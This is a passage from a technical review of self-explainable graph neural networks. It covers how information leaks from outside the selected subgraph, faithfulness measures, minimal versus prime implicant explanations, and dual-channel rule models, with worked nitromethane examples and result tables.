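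Rules that keep a fixed share of the edges are unstable for a simpler reason. Deleting edges can shrink R even if the remaining edges keep their scores. For example, a rule that keeps one third of the edges selects two of nitromethane's six bonds, but only one of the three left after the C–H bonds are deleted. Keeping a fixed number of edges avoids this problem, though the ranking of the edges can still change.

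GISST's scores, by contrast, depend only on raw features, so with a fixed threshold, deleting other parts of the molecule cannot change the selected subgraph R. But its prediction also depends on atoms outside R, because it uses a soft mask and its readout covers every atom. Deleting a hydrogen outside R leaves R unchanged but changes the vector from which GISST predicts the label.

Stability guarantees sufficiency but isn't necessary for it. With a closed predictor, sufficiency requires only that g(e(G′)) = g(R), and g can give the same output for different subgraphs. If the predictor in the first example outputs the same probabilities with and without the C–N bond, deleting the bond doesn't change the prediction, but the user would still see two different explanations for almost the same molecule.

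Azzolin and colleagues extend the argument to strict necessity by adding a third condition, that the predictor g is injective. They reason that if g never gives the same output for two different subgraphs, any change to R changes the prediction. This holds only if the rest of the graph contains no substitute for R. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and the selector returns the first complete one in its list. Cutting a bond in that group makes the selector return the other. The predictor then receives an identical subgraph and gives the same output, so R was not necessary.

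Azzolin and colleagues describe their construction as more a conceptual blueprint than a model design. It also leaves open which property of R determines the label, since a stable selector and a closed predictor can still rely on label encoding, where the predictor infers the label from which subgraph was selected.

### Four routes from the complement to the predictor

In the code of most two-stage GNNs, the predictor does not depend only on the selected subgraph, although the formula f(G) = g(e(G)) suggests that it does. Azzolin and colleagues identify four ways that information from the rest of the graph can reach the predictor.

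Some predictors start from the selector's node vectors instead of the raw features. The selector computes these vectors by message passing over the whole graph before it scores anything, so they can contain information from outside the selected subgraph. With the additive message passing used above, the nitrogen of nitromethane has the vector (3, 2, 4, 4) after two layers. The 3 is the number of hydrogens on the carbon, so a predictor that receives only the nitro group with these vectors still receives the hydrogen count. Supplying raw features instead prevents this. GSAT does so, which shows that sharing one GNN between the two stages does not in itself pass information from the complement to the predictor.

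Raw features can also contain information from the complement. In SST2, a Transformer language model computes each word's features from the whole sentence, so the vector for "good" can already reflect a "not" elsewhere. Deleting the node for "not" leaves that vector unchanged, so tests that delete nodes or edges cannot detect this influence.

Soft masks open a second route, because edges outside the displayed subgraph keep a score above zero. In GSAT these scores drift towards r, which is usually 0.7 but is 0.5 on BA-2Motifs and MUTAG. Suppose the two N–O bonds of nitromethane score 1 and the other four bonds score 0.7. The table shows the messages through two layers of the predictor with a hard mask that keeps only the N–O bonds, with the soft mask, and with the soft mask after one C–H bond is deleted. The remaining scores stay fixed, as they would with a perfectly stable selector.

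| Vector (H, C, N, O) | Hard mask | Soft mask | Soft mask, one C–H bond deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon after one layer | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (2.1, 1, 0.7, 0) | (1.4, 1, 0.7, 0) |
| Nitrogen after one layer | (0, 0, 1, 2) | (0, 0.7, 1, 2) | (0, 0.7, 1, 2) |
| Nitrogen after two layers | (0, 0, 3, 4) | (1.47, 1.4, 3.49, 4) | (0.98, 1.4, 3.49, 4) |

Each hydrogen's message crosses two unselected bonds, C–H and C–N, and reaches the nitrogen with a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The nitrogen's first entry is therefore 1.47 with three hydrogens and 0.98 with two. If the last layer predicts "mutagenic" when this entry exceeds 1.2, deleting one hydrogen changes the label. Lowering the scores to 0.1 doesn't solve this, because the entry would be 0.03 with three hydrogens and 0.02 with two, and the network could learn a boundary of 0.025 just as well.

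A user looking at the explanation may not be able to tell that edges missing from the picture still affect the prediction. In its figures, *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* rescales the scores in each graph so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and draws each edge with a matching transparency. If the scores are 0.7 and 1, the edges at 0.7 are invisible, although the model still passes 70% of each message along them.

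The readout is a third route by which discarded atoms can affect the prediction. Even a hard mask leaves these atoms in the graph as isolated nodes, and a readout over all nodes includes them. After one layer with the hard mask, the vectors of the nitro group's three atoms sum to (0, 0, 3, 4). The sum over all seven atoms is (3, 1, 3, 4), where the first two entries count the three hydrogens and one carbon in the complement.

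The last route is non-local aggregation. Some GNNs add a virtual node that exchanges messages with every other node, so distant parts of a graph can influence each other within a few layers. Even when the bonds in nitromethane are masked, the virtual node collects the full count of atoms, (3, 1, 1, 2), and passes it to the nitrogen in the next step.

According to Azzolin and colleagues, GISST and GSAT both use soft scores and a readout over all nodes. RAGE, another two-stage model, does too, and trains its stages by bilevel optimisation. GSAT also has versions with a virtual node, and researchers choose between the versions by validation accuracy. Choosing this way does not penalise a leak, and may favour one if the leaked information helps the model predict.

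### What happened when researchers closed the routes

Azzolin and colleagues modified existing models to close these routes and measured the effect on accuracy and on Faith, the combined score for sufficiency and necessity. They used straight-through estimation to get hard scores, gave the predictor raw features if it did not already receive them, and removed virtual nodes. To restrict the readout, they multiplied each node's final vector by the average score of the node's edges.

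The readout repair reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. In the soft-mask example above, each hydrogen would keep a weight of 0.7. With hard scores, each hydrogen would have a weight of 0, but the nitrogen would have a weight of two thirds because one of its three bonds, the C–N bond, has a score of 0. If the average covers all the original edges, deleting that bond would raise the nitrogen's weight to 1. The complement could therefore still affect the output slightly after all four repairs.

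To measure Faith, the researchers altered the explanation and the complement of up to 800 graphs, eight times each. They tested necessity by deleting random edges from the explanation. They tested sufficiency by either deleting random edges from the complement or replacing it with another graph's complement. They tried explanations made of the top 30%, 60% and 90% of edges and reported the best result. Their d is the sum of absolute differences, so Faith can reach at most about 93%.

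The table shows results for GSAT and RAGE, averaged over five training runs. BBBP is a dataset of 2,050 compounds labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain.

| Model | Motif2 accuracy | Motif2 Faith | BBBP accuracy | BBBP Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 92% | 61% | 79% | 27% |
| GSAT, restricted readout | 92% | 63% | 80% | 33% |
| GSAT, hard scores | 53% | 24% | 71% | 31% |
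| GSAT, both | 57% | 37% | 73% | 33% |
| RAGE | 83% | 64% | 82% | 33% |
| RAGE, restricted readout | 85% | 66% | 84% | 33% |
| RAGE, hard scores | 85% | 65% | 84% | 46% |
| RAGE, both | 83% | 64% | 82% | 43% |

Restricting the readout was the most reliable fix. Across all models and datasets in the main comparison, it raised Faith in 10 of 15 cases, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in one. Many of the gains were only one or two points, about as large as the variation between training runs. The largest gain was on Motif2, where Faith rose from 38% to 54% for CIGA, a model designed to generalise to new kinds of graphs.

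The count of 15 leaves out six cases from two datasets, SST2 and LBAPcore, a collection of molecules from chemical assays. The same repair raised Faith in two of these cases and lowered it in four. Azzolin and colleagues argue that these datasets are unsuitable for subgraph explanations because the label may depend on the whole graph. Their argument is supported by two findings: the selectors gave nearly the same score to every edge, and an ordinary GNN predicted about as accurately as the specialised models. But a user who applies a two-stage model to a new task will not usually know in advance whether the dataset is suitable.

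Hard scores had less consistent effects. They raised RAGE's Faith on BBBP from 33% to 46% without reducing accuracy, and produced the same gain on the synthetic dataset BaMS. For GSAT on Motif2, they cut accuracy from 92% to 53%. Accuracy on the training data was equally low, so the model had failed to learn the task. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of gradient descent when scores are exactly zero, and suggest more advanced methods for training with hard masks.

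In a separate experiment on Motif2 graphs with unfamiliar bases, hard scores raised GSAT's accuracy from 75% to 86% but lowered its Faith from 58% to 42%. One possible reason for the lower Faith is that the selector is unstable. If an edge's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a soft mask barely changes, but a hard mask removes the edge. A predictor that uses only the selected subgraph can therefore be more sensitive to small changes in the selector's scores. The published results aren't enough to confirm this explanation because they combine sufficiency and necessity in one number.

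The repairs worked best together on CMNIST, a version of the handwritten digits whose test images have colours that never occur in training. Using hard scores, restricting the readout and removing the virtual node raised the accuracy of LECI, another model for unfamiliar graphs, from 26% to 75% and its Faith from 48% to 61%. Looking at Faith alone can be misleading, though. On the same dataset, giving CIGA's predictor raw features raised Faith from 36% to 49% but lowered accuracy from 23% to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

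Azzolin and colleagues conclude that selectors need to become more stable, because blocking leaks into the predictor is not enough. They suggest training techniques such as adversarial methods, contrastive learning and data augmentation, which could teach a model to ignore changes to the complement.

### The average subgraph and the average prediction

Chen and colleagues criticise soft masks for another reason. GSAT's scores are probabilities that define a random subgraph, and the natural prediction from them is the average of the predictor's outputs over all the subgraphs:

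F(p) = sum over all subgraphs R of g(R) × P(R)

P(R) = (product of p over edges in R) × (product of 1 − p over the other edges)

Chen and colleagues call F the subgraph multilinear extension. "Multilinear" means that F changes linearly with any one edge's score if the other scores stay fixed. Computing F exactly takes 2ᵐ runs of the predictor g for a graph with m edges. With a soft mask, g runs only once, on a single weighted graph that averages the subgraphs. The result, g(average subgraph), generally differs from F, which is the average of g over the subgraphs.

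Suppose each N–O bond of nitromethane scores 0.9, and the predictor outputs 1 if the nitrogen has at least two oxygen neighbours and 0 otherwise. Both bonds appear in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the random subgraphs, so the average prediction is 0.81. With the soft mask, the nitrogen's oxygen entry is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. This is less than two, so the predictor outputs 0, even though 81% of the random subgraphs contain the nitro group.

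The abrupt threshold makes this example extreme, but Chen and colleagues prove that the problem also affects linear GNNs with more than one layer. One cause is that a message can cross an edge in the first layer and return in the second, which multiplies it by the edge's weight twice. If the edge's score is 0.5, the soft mask gives the returning message a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The random subgraphs include the edge half the time, so the message's weight is either 1 or 0 and averages 0.5.

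To see how much predictions depend on the scores, Chen and colleagues replaced the learned mask with random masks whose scores had a similar distribution. They measured the average change in the output, which they call counterfactual fidelity. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, this fidelity was two to three times lower for GSAT than for a simulation that averaged predictions over 10 or 100 random subgraphs, so GSAT's predictor responded less to which edges the selector favoured. However, the random masks change scores inside and outside the explanation at the same time, so this measure differs from necessity.

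GMT-lin, one of two versions of Chen and colleagues' own model, GMT, applies the mask in only one round of message passing and runs the others without weights. In a linear network, the output then changes linearly with the scores, so the average subgraph gives the average prediction. But the unweighted rounds cover the whole graph and mix the complement into the node vectors, so the prediction no longer depends only on the selected subgraph.

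GMT-sam draws several random subgraphs, makes a prediction from each and averages the results. It uses Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimation to train the selector. The approximation improves with more draws, but the theoretical guarantee is loose. With two labels and 100 draws, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.4 with 98% probability. To avoid repeated sampling after training, Chen and colleagues freeze the selector and train a new predictor for it that needs only one run.

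On Spurious-Motif, where the base is a misleading clue in training, GMT-sam's explanations matched the planted shapes better than GSAT's. The explanation AUC rose from 74% to 86% at b = 0.5 and from 65% to 73% at b = 0.9. On handwritten digits it rose from 80% to 87%. These are measures of plausibility, but GMT also had higher counterfactual fidelity on Spurious-Motif. The accuracy results show what the new predictor contributed:

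| Model | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |
| GSAT, new predictor | 46.5% | 45.1% | 47.8% |
| GMT-sam before retraining | 46.9% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| GMT-sam, new predictor | 60.1% | 54.3% | 55.8% |

Neither sampling nor retraining GSAT's predictor improved accuracy much on its own. Combining them produced large gains, which suggests that sampling had produced a better selector that the original predictor did not fully use. On ordinary datasets the gains over GSAT were much smaller, at about one percentage point in AUC on the HIV drug data and half a point in accuracy on SST2.

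GMT-sam does not by itself satisfy the closed-predictor condition for the subgraph that a user sees. Each run of the predictor uses a random subgraph in which every edge is either present or absent, which is an improvement on a weighted graph. But the final prediction is an average over these subgraphs. An edge with a score of 0.7 appears in 70% of them, so it can influence the average even if the displayed explanation omits it. A single subgraph is therefore a complete explanation only if all the scores are close to 0 or 1.

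### Why one-stage networks cannot do the same

A one-stage GNN has no selection step that could remove the complement's influence. This is why, as Azzolin and colleagues showed, the only strictly faithful explanation of an injective network's graph classification under deletions is the whole graph.

Suppose an explanation leaves out an edge. Deleting that edge produces a different graph, and an injective network gives a different output for it, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. The whole graph is strictly sufficient because nothing lies outside it to alter. It is also strictly necessary because any deletion changes the output.

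By the same reasoning, when a network labels individual nodes, the strictly faithful explanation for a node is always the neighbourhood from which messages can reach it. In a two-layer network, for example, an oxygen atom in nitromethane receives messages from the nitrogen, the carbon and the other oxygen, but not from the hydrogens, which are three bonds away. This neighbourhood is the same whatever the network has learned, so a user could work it out from the number of layers without training the network.

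Injective GNNs can distinguish as many graphs as the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure that compares graphs by repeatedly relabelling nodes according to their neighbours. Azzolin and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between how much a regular GNN can distinguish and how useful its faithful explanations are. However, the result depends on a strict definition, under which a deletion that moves a probability from 0.9000 to 0.8999 counts as a change. If only a change of label counts, a much smaller explanation can be sufficient. Allowing additions as well as deletions makes the strict definition even harder to satisfy, because someone could add the pattern of another class to the graph, and a strictly faithful explanation might then not exist.

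A two-stage model can avoid the trade-off by discarding everything outside the selected subgraph before the predictor runs, but not if it uses a soft mask that gives every edge a positive weight. If the predictor distinguishes all weighted graphs, deleting any edge then changes its output, so the only strictly faithful explanation is again the whole graph. By this definition, GSAT with scores of 0.7 on the remaining edges has no advantage over a one-stage network.

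### Why sufficiency matters for unfamiliar graphs

Domain-invariant GNNs, such as CIGA and LECI, use the two-stage design to make reliable predictions in new settings, or domains. Their selector is trained to find the part of the graph whose relationship with the label is the same in every domain. In Motif2, this invariant part is the planted shape, while the base differs between domains. Researchers usually judge these selectors by plausibility, meaning how closely R matches the invariant part.

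Azzolin and colleagues show that selecting exactly the right subgraph does not guarantee an invariant prediction across domains. Suppose the selector returns exactly the planted house, but R is not strictly sufficient. Then some change to the base, which is the part that varies between domains, alters the model's output even though the explanation stays the same. The argument assumes that a new domain could produce that change.

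They also derive a bound on how differently a model can behave in two domains. It concerns the average probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The difference between this average in the training domain and in the new domain is at most the sum of three kinds of error, each counted in both domains:

- how far the edges of R are from those of the true invariant subgraph, multiplied by a constant for how strongly the output responds to changes in edges
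- how far the node features of R are from the true ones, multiplied by a similar constant for features
- the raw Suf score of R, which is the average change in output when the complement changes

The proof compares both domains with an ideal selector, which always finds the invariant subgraph and therefore gives the same prediction in both. Replacing the ideal subgraph with R adds the errors in edges and features, and replacing R with the whole graph adds the error in sufficiency. When R is perfect in both domains but has a raw Suf of 0.1 in the training domain and 0.3 in the new one, the average probabilities can differ by up to 0.4, whereas they must be equal if both Suf scores are zero.

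The bound limits only the difference between domains, so a model that predicts equally badly in both satisfies it. The derivation also assumes that the prediction from R alone equals the average prediction over altered complements, which may not be true of an actual network.

Errors in the node features are easy to overlook. In CMNIST the digits themselves are coloured, so a selector that picks exactly the right patches still passes a misleading colour to the predictor. Of 13 methods Azzolin and colleagues reviewed, only LECI and LRI address the invariance of node features.

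To test this connection, they trained LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three synthetic datasets and compared the nine resulting models. Models with higher combined scores for plausibility and faithfulness had smaller differences in probability between domains, with a correlation of −0.83 (p = 0.01). For differences in accuracy, the correlation was −0.74 (p = 0.02). Nine is a small sample, and the combined score does not separate the effect of faithfulness from that of plausibility. CIGA's explanations tended to be more plausible but less sufficient than GSAT's, and the two models' predictions changed about as much between domains. Only LECI's predictions changed considerably less, on two of the three datasets, where its explanations also scored best on both plausibility and sufficiency.

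## Which subgraph the training losses favour

A molecule may contain several subgraphs that would each be enough for a correct prediction. The classification loss alone does not distinguish between them, but the size penalty in GISST and SMGNN and the bottleneck penalty in GSAT, LRI and GMT do. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that, under idealised assumptions, both penalties favour the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph. That subgraph is a good explanation when the task is to detect whether a pattern is present, but for tasks about the graph as a whole it can be a single node or edge that reveals almost nothing about how the model decides.

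### Minimal explanations and the theorem

A subgraph R of G is a minimal explanation of the prediction f(G) if f(R) = f(G) and no smaller subgraph of G gives the same prediction. Size can mean the number of edges, nodes or features, and one graph can have several minimal explanations of the same size. The February 2025 preprint called them "trivial explanations", but the June 2025 revision and the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, use "minimal explanations".

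The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The predictor g outputs the correct label for any graph it receives, including small fragments.
- The whole model, f(G) = g(e(G)), is also correct on every graph.
- The scores are hard. Selected edges score 1, and all others score 0 in GISST or r in GSAT.

Under these assumptions, the average loss is as low as possible exactly when the selector returns a minimal explanation for every graph.

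The proof first reduces both penalties to a count of edges. With hard scores, GISST's entropy term is zero and its size term is λ₁ × |R| / |E|, where |R| is the number of selected edges and |E| the number in the graph. In GSAT, an edge with score r adds nothing to the penalty and an edge with score 1 adds ln(1/r) before weighting by β, so the penalty is β × |R| × ln(1/r). Because the model is always correct, the proof treats the classification loss as already minimal. The total loss can then fall only if the selector keeps fewer edges, so it is lowest for the smallest R for which g still outputs the right label.

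A minimal explanation is defined by the whole model's output for R, so the proof also has to show that f(R) = f(G). The model f and the predictor g are both always correct, so f(R) and g(R) both equal the true label of R. Since g(R) is also f(G), it follows that f(R) = f(G). Conversely, if the selector already returns minimal explanations, any smaller selection would make a prediction wrong, so the loss cannot fall further.

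Suppose the task is to detect a nitro group and the input is nitromethane. The table uses λ₁ = 1 and r = 0.7, and gives GSAT's penalty before it is multiplied by β.

| Selected bonds | Label from a correct predictor | Size term | Bottleneck term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Nitro group | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| Both N–O bonds and the C–N bond | Nitro group | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Both N–O bonds | Nitro group | 0.33 | 0.71 |
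| One N–O bond | No nitro group | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Selecting only one N–O bond would lower both penalties further, but the prediction would be wrong, so the minimal explanation is the pair of N–O bonds.

### What the assumptions do

The assumption about the predictor excludes the single N–O bond. A real predictor trains only on the subgraphs that the selector passes to it, so it need not be right about other fragments. Suppose every training graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle, and triangles occur only in houses. The predictor can then label any triangle "house", and the losses favour the triangle's three edges over the house's six. Azzolin and colleagues show that, without this assumption, the predictor may even use an irrelevant node as a code for the label. The assumption is also hard to interpret for molecules, since nobody can test whether two bonds on their own cause mutations.

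Perfect accuracy removes the trade-off between accuracy and size that the penalty weights normally control. But the cross-entropy keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, even when its prediction is already correct. With SMGNN's usual weights, dropping all six bonds of nitromethane would lower the loss by 0.001, as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.990 to 0.991. A trained model can therefore keep edges it doesn't need to predict the right label if they make it slightly more confident.

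Hard scores matter because a model with a soft mask can reduce its penalty without selecting fewer edges. It can give both N–O bonds a score of 0.1 and compensate with larger weights in the predictor, which lowers the size term from 0.33 to 0.03. Even with SMGNN's entropy term, the total penalty is only 0.12, so the loss does not necessarily lead to the hard scores that the theorem assumes.

GSAT has a further problem: its unselected edges still carry messages with weight r, while the proof assumes that the predictor receives only the edges that score 1. If the predictor can also use the other edges, a model that selects none incurs no penalty and may still predict well. This probably happened on RedBlueNodes, a synthetic dataset of random graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task is to tell whether there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones. GSAT reached 99% accuracy there, but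 *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* reports that most edges scored close to 0.3, the value of r for this dataset, so no subgraph stood out as the explanation.

The theorem doesn't cover DIR, which fixes the size of R in advance. But the paper says its findings should apply to many post-hoc methods, including GNNExplainer, because they also search for a minimal subgraph that explains the prediction.

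### Prime implicant explanations

A minimal explanation gets the right label when the rest of the graph is gone, but it may lose that label when part of the rest returns. A prime implicant explanation keeps it. Formally, a subgraph R of G is one if:

- f(R′) = f(G) for every graph R′ with R ⊆ R′ ⊆ G.
- No smaller part of R has the same property.

The term comes from logic. The formula "(A and B) or C" has two prime implicants, "A and B" and "C". Each guarantees that the formula is true, but would not if any part of it were removed. A formula can be reconstructed from its full set of prime implicants. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives "sufficient reasons" and "abductive explanations" as other names for prime implicant explanations.

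A triangle is enough to show the difference between the two kinds of explanation. Consider two classifiers, written with E(x, y) for "an edge joins x and y":

- Some edge exists: ∃x ∃y E(x, y)
- Every node has an edge: ∀x ∃y E(x, y)

The classifiers "some edge exists" and "every node has an edge" both output yes for the triangle and for a single edge with its two endpoints. A single edge is therefore a minimal explanation for either classifier. It is also a prime implicant explanation for "some edge exists", because adding nodes or edges doesn't remove the edge. It is not one for "every node has an edge", because adding back the third node without its edges leaves that node isolated and changes the output to no. A prime implicant explanation for this classifier needs two edges, which together reach all three nodes.

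| Classifier | Minimal explanations | Prime implicant explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Some edge exists | Any one edge | Any one edge |
| Every node has an edge | Any one edge | Any two edges |

If the triangle's nodes have identical features, a GNN selector cannot select only one of its edges. Message passing gives all three nodes the same vector, so all three edges get the same score, and a threshold keeps either all of them or none. The theorem assumes that the model is expressive enough to avoid this problem. On symmetrical graphs, such as many molecules, a GNN may be unable to reach the lowest loss that the theorem describes.

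### Tasks that ask whether a pattern is present

The agreement for "some edge exists" extends to any task of detecting whether a graph contains a certain pattern, such as a nitro group, a ring or a house. If the answer is yes, every minimal explanation is also a prime implicant explanation. A minimal explanation contains one complete copy of the pattern, so the answer stays yes when other parts of the graph are added. Removing anything from the explanation changes the answer, because no smaller subgraph gives a yes.

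A prime implicant explanation need not be minimal. For example, if the task is to find a triangle or a square and a graph has one of each, both shapes are prime implicant explanations, but only the triangle is minimal because it has fewer edges.

This result is the best theoretical support for the size and bottleneck penalties. Many practical tasks depend on patterns, such as the groups of atoms that chemists treat as warnings of toxicity. For these tasks, the ideal selector returns a compact subgraph that keeps the prediction the same no matter what is deleted from the rest of the graph.

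The theorem in the paper covers all "purely existential" formulas, which can also require an edge to be absent. For these, the result depends on what counts as a subgraph. Suppose the task is to find a chain of three nodes whose ends are not linked, and the graph is a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner. The answer is yes because of the fourth node. But two edges of the triangle also form such a chain on their own, so they are a minimal explanation. Adding the triangle's third edge to them links the ends and changes the answer to no. The proof sketch avoids this case by using induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between their nodes. A selector that scores edges separately can return subgraphs that are not induced, so for these models the agreement can be relied on only if the pattern doesn't require anything to be absent.

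The theorem also applies only to positive answers. If a molecule has no nitro group, none of its subgraphs has one either, so any single atom is a minimal explanation for "no nitro group". It is also a prime implicant explanation if explanations must contain at least one node. The two notions agree here, but the user learns nothing from the atom. Evidence that something is absent is spread over the whole graph, so a small subgraph cannot show it.

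### Tasks about every node or about numbers

Minimal explanations can be misleading when the label depends on the whole graph. For example, suppose a graph has three nodes and a single edge, between the first and the second. The classifier "every node has an edge" outputs no because the third node is isolated, so a user would expect the third node to be the explanation. But any node taken alone has no edges, so the first node is an equally valid minimal explanation, even though it has an edge in the full graph.

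Counting tasks such as RedBlueNodes have the same problem. Suppose a graph has 60 red nodes and 40 blue ones. One red node alone satisfies "at least as many red as blue", so it is a minimal explanation. A prime implicant explanation needs 40 red nodes, because with fewer, adding back all 40 blue nodes would change the answer. The single red node would also be a minimal explanation for the classifier "some node is red", so a user cannot tell from it that the model compares red and blue counts.

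*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* states this ambiguity as a theorem. It requires only that the explanations of two different classifiers differ on at least one graph where both give the same answer. Minimal explanations can fail this requirement, as the two classifiers from the triangle example show. When both answer yes, the minimal explanations for each classifier are the graph's individual edges. Both answer no only when the graph has no edges, and then the minimal explanations for each are the individual nodes. The classifiers disagree on graphs that have both edges and an isolated node, but their explanations for other graphs don't reveal this.

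Collecting more explanations doesn't help. Some methods combine the explanations of many graphs into a description of the whole model, but here the two collections would be identical for each answer. According to the paper's lay summary, a model "might give the same explanation for different reasons."

Prime implicant explanations do distinguish the two classifiers, as the triangle shows. Across all possible graphs, they are also never less informative than minimal explanations. When a minimal explanation R is itself the input graph, no smaller part of it gets the same label and the input has no other parts to add back, so R is a prime implicant explanation of its own prediction. Two classifiers that share all their prime implicant explanations for a label must therefore share all their minimal ones.

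### Several copies of the same pattern

Even where the two notions agree, a minimal explanation can be unnecessary. In the earlier example of a molecule with two nitro groups, either group is a minimal explanation for "contains a nitro group", but its necessity is zero because the other group preserves the label, so its Faith score is also zero. If a chemist removed the highlighted group, the model's prediction would not change.

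More generally, an explanation R has non-zero necessity against deletions exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation of the prediction. If no deletion from R changes the label, then the rest of the graph fixes the label whatever part of R is present, so it contains a prime implicant explanation that doesn't overlap with R. With two separate nitro groups, an explanation must include a bond from each to have any necessity, and at least one complete group to be sufficient.

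For "some edge exists", only an explanation that contains every edge has non-zero necessity. If the explanation is the whole triangle and every way of deleting one or more edges is equally likely, the label changes in one case out of seven, when all three edges are deleted. In a graph with ten edges, it changes in one case out of 1,023. Even the best possible explanation can have very low necessity because the graph contains so much redundant evidence, so a low Faith score on such a task does not show that the selector has chosen badly.

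### The cost of stronger explanations

Prime implicant and fully faithful explanations can be very large, which is a drawback of training models to return them instead. For the rule "every node has an edge", a prime implicant explanation is an edge cover, a set of edges that together reach every node, so a graph with 100 nodes needs at least 50 edges. Even for a rule as short as "some edge exists", the explanation with the highest Faith score is the whole graph.

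Subgraphs that fix the prediction are also hard to compute. Checking that a subgraph does so requires showing that no combination of added parts would change the prediction. For multilayer perceptrons, the standard feed-forward networks, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this check is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is thought to be harder still, because even if each check were instant, there would be an enormous number of candidate sets to search. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves the same for networks with continuous inputs.

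*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* notes that computing even one prime implicant explanation, not necessarily the smallest, is NP-hard if nothing is known about the form of the classifier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers the counterpart for necessity, contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose alteration changes the prediction. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a contrastive reason with no superfluous features for every neural network, even when the altered values come only from a given dataset.

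These proofs concern worst cases, so particular networks may be easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to find sufficient explanations from which no feature can be removed, using a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The procedure starts from the whole input and discards a feature whenever the verifier confirms that the remaining ones still determine the prediction. However, each confirmation requires solving an instance of the hard checking problem, and the result may not be the smallest explanation.

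Simple models are an exception. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* shows that finding the smallest sufficient set for a single-layer perceptron takes polynomial time, because it is enough to rank the features by importance and test the top few.

### Dual-channel networks

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposes keeping minimal explanations for patterns and using a simple rule for whatever a subgraph expresses badly. Its dual-channel GNN has a subgraph channel, which is an ordinary two-stage model f₁, and a rule channel f₂. A small network called "aggr" combines their outputs:

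f(G) = aggr( f₁(G), f₂(G) )

f₂(G) = sigmoid( W × (sum of the node features) + b )

The rule channel ignores the edges and computes a weighted sum of feature totals, such as the numbers of red and blue nodes. Weight decay pushes unneeded weights in W towards zero, so a user can read the remaining weights as a rule. On RedBlueNodes, the red and blue weights were opposite in sign and about equal in size, which amounts to the rule "at least as many red nodes as blue".

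TopoFeature, another synthetic dataset, needs both channels. Its positive graphs contain a cycle and at least two red nodes. In one run, the rule channel learned a weight of 0.89 for red nodes and a constant of −1.3, so it output yes if 0.89 × (number of red nodes) was at least 1.3. The threshold was therefore 1.46 red nodes, which means at least two in practice. The average threshold across ten runs was 1.23, which also rounds up to two.

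The combining network also has to be readable. It assigns a relevance score to each channel, and during training a falling temperature pushes the channels' outputs towards 0 or 1. Without the falling temperature, accuracy on TopoFeature was 95% instead of 100%, and the threshold averaged 0.17 and varied widely between runs. The combining network had apparently used the rule channel's degree of confidence as extra information, so the rule's apparent meaning was no longer correct. An ordinary multilayer perceptron in its place reached 99% but didn't show how it combined the channels.

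The model used suitable channels on the synthetic tasks. It relied on the rule for RedBlueNodes, on the subgraph for GOODMotif (whose graphs combine bases and planted shapes as in Motif2), and on both channels for TopoFeature, where switching off either one cut accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 60%.

On real data the changes in performance were small. On AIDS, a set of compounds labelled by their activity against HIV, the F1 score rose from 97% to 99%. Accuracy rose by one or two points on SST2 and by at most one point on MUTAG and the handwritten digits. On BBBP, performance fell by about one point.

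On the AIDS dataset, the rule was more revealing than the scores. When the researchers gave the linear model easy access to the number of atoms and penalised complexity heavily, it separated the classes at a threshold of about 13 atoms, with an F1 score of 99%. Two-stage models without a rule channel scored between 68% and 70% under a similar penalty. These averages exclude the one or two runs out of ten in which each dual-channel model did not use the rule. A user who saw only highlighted atoms would have had little chance of discovering that the number of atoms was enough to separate the classes.

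The largest gains and losses came on graphs unlike the training data. TopoFeature has one test set with larger graphs and one with a different type of random base, and GOODMotif has two test sets with unfamiliar bases.

| Model | TopoFeature, larger graphs | TopoFeature, new bases | GOODMotif, first set | GOODMotif, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 81% | 87% | 67% | 57% |
| GSAT with rule channel | 87% | 86% | 72% | 49% |
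| SMGNN | 55% | 75% | 65% | 62% |
| SMGNN with rule channel | 93% | 98% | 82% | 43% |

SMGNN's gain on TopoFeature makes sense, because counting red nodes works the same way in a graph of any size and the subgraph channel only has to recognise the cycle. The GOODMotif results are harder to explain, because the model hardly uses the rule channel there. The paper attributes them to the general instability of models that have no special training for unfamiliar graphs. That may be right, but accuracy fell on the second set for both GSAT and SMGNN by more than the usual variation between runs, so adding a channel may have side effects even when the model appears not to use it.

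The rule channel also affected the explanations. Without it, SMGNN highlighted the cycle on TopoFeature but not the red nodes, although both are part of the pattern and belong in a minimal explanation. With it, the highlighted cycle fairly represented what the subgraph channel had to find. The researchers measured the difference by dividing the Faith score of randomly shuffled explanations by that of the real ones. A ratio near 0 is good, and a ratio of 1 means the real explanations are no better than random. Adding the rule channel lowered SMGNN's ratio from 0.65 to 0.04, but GSAT's barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.39.

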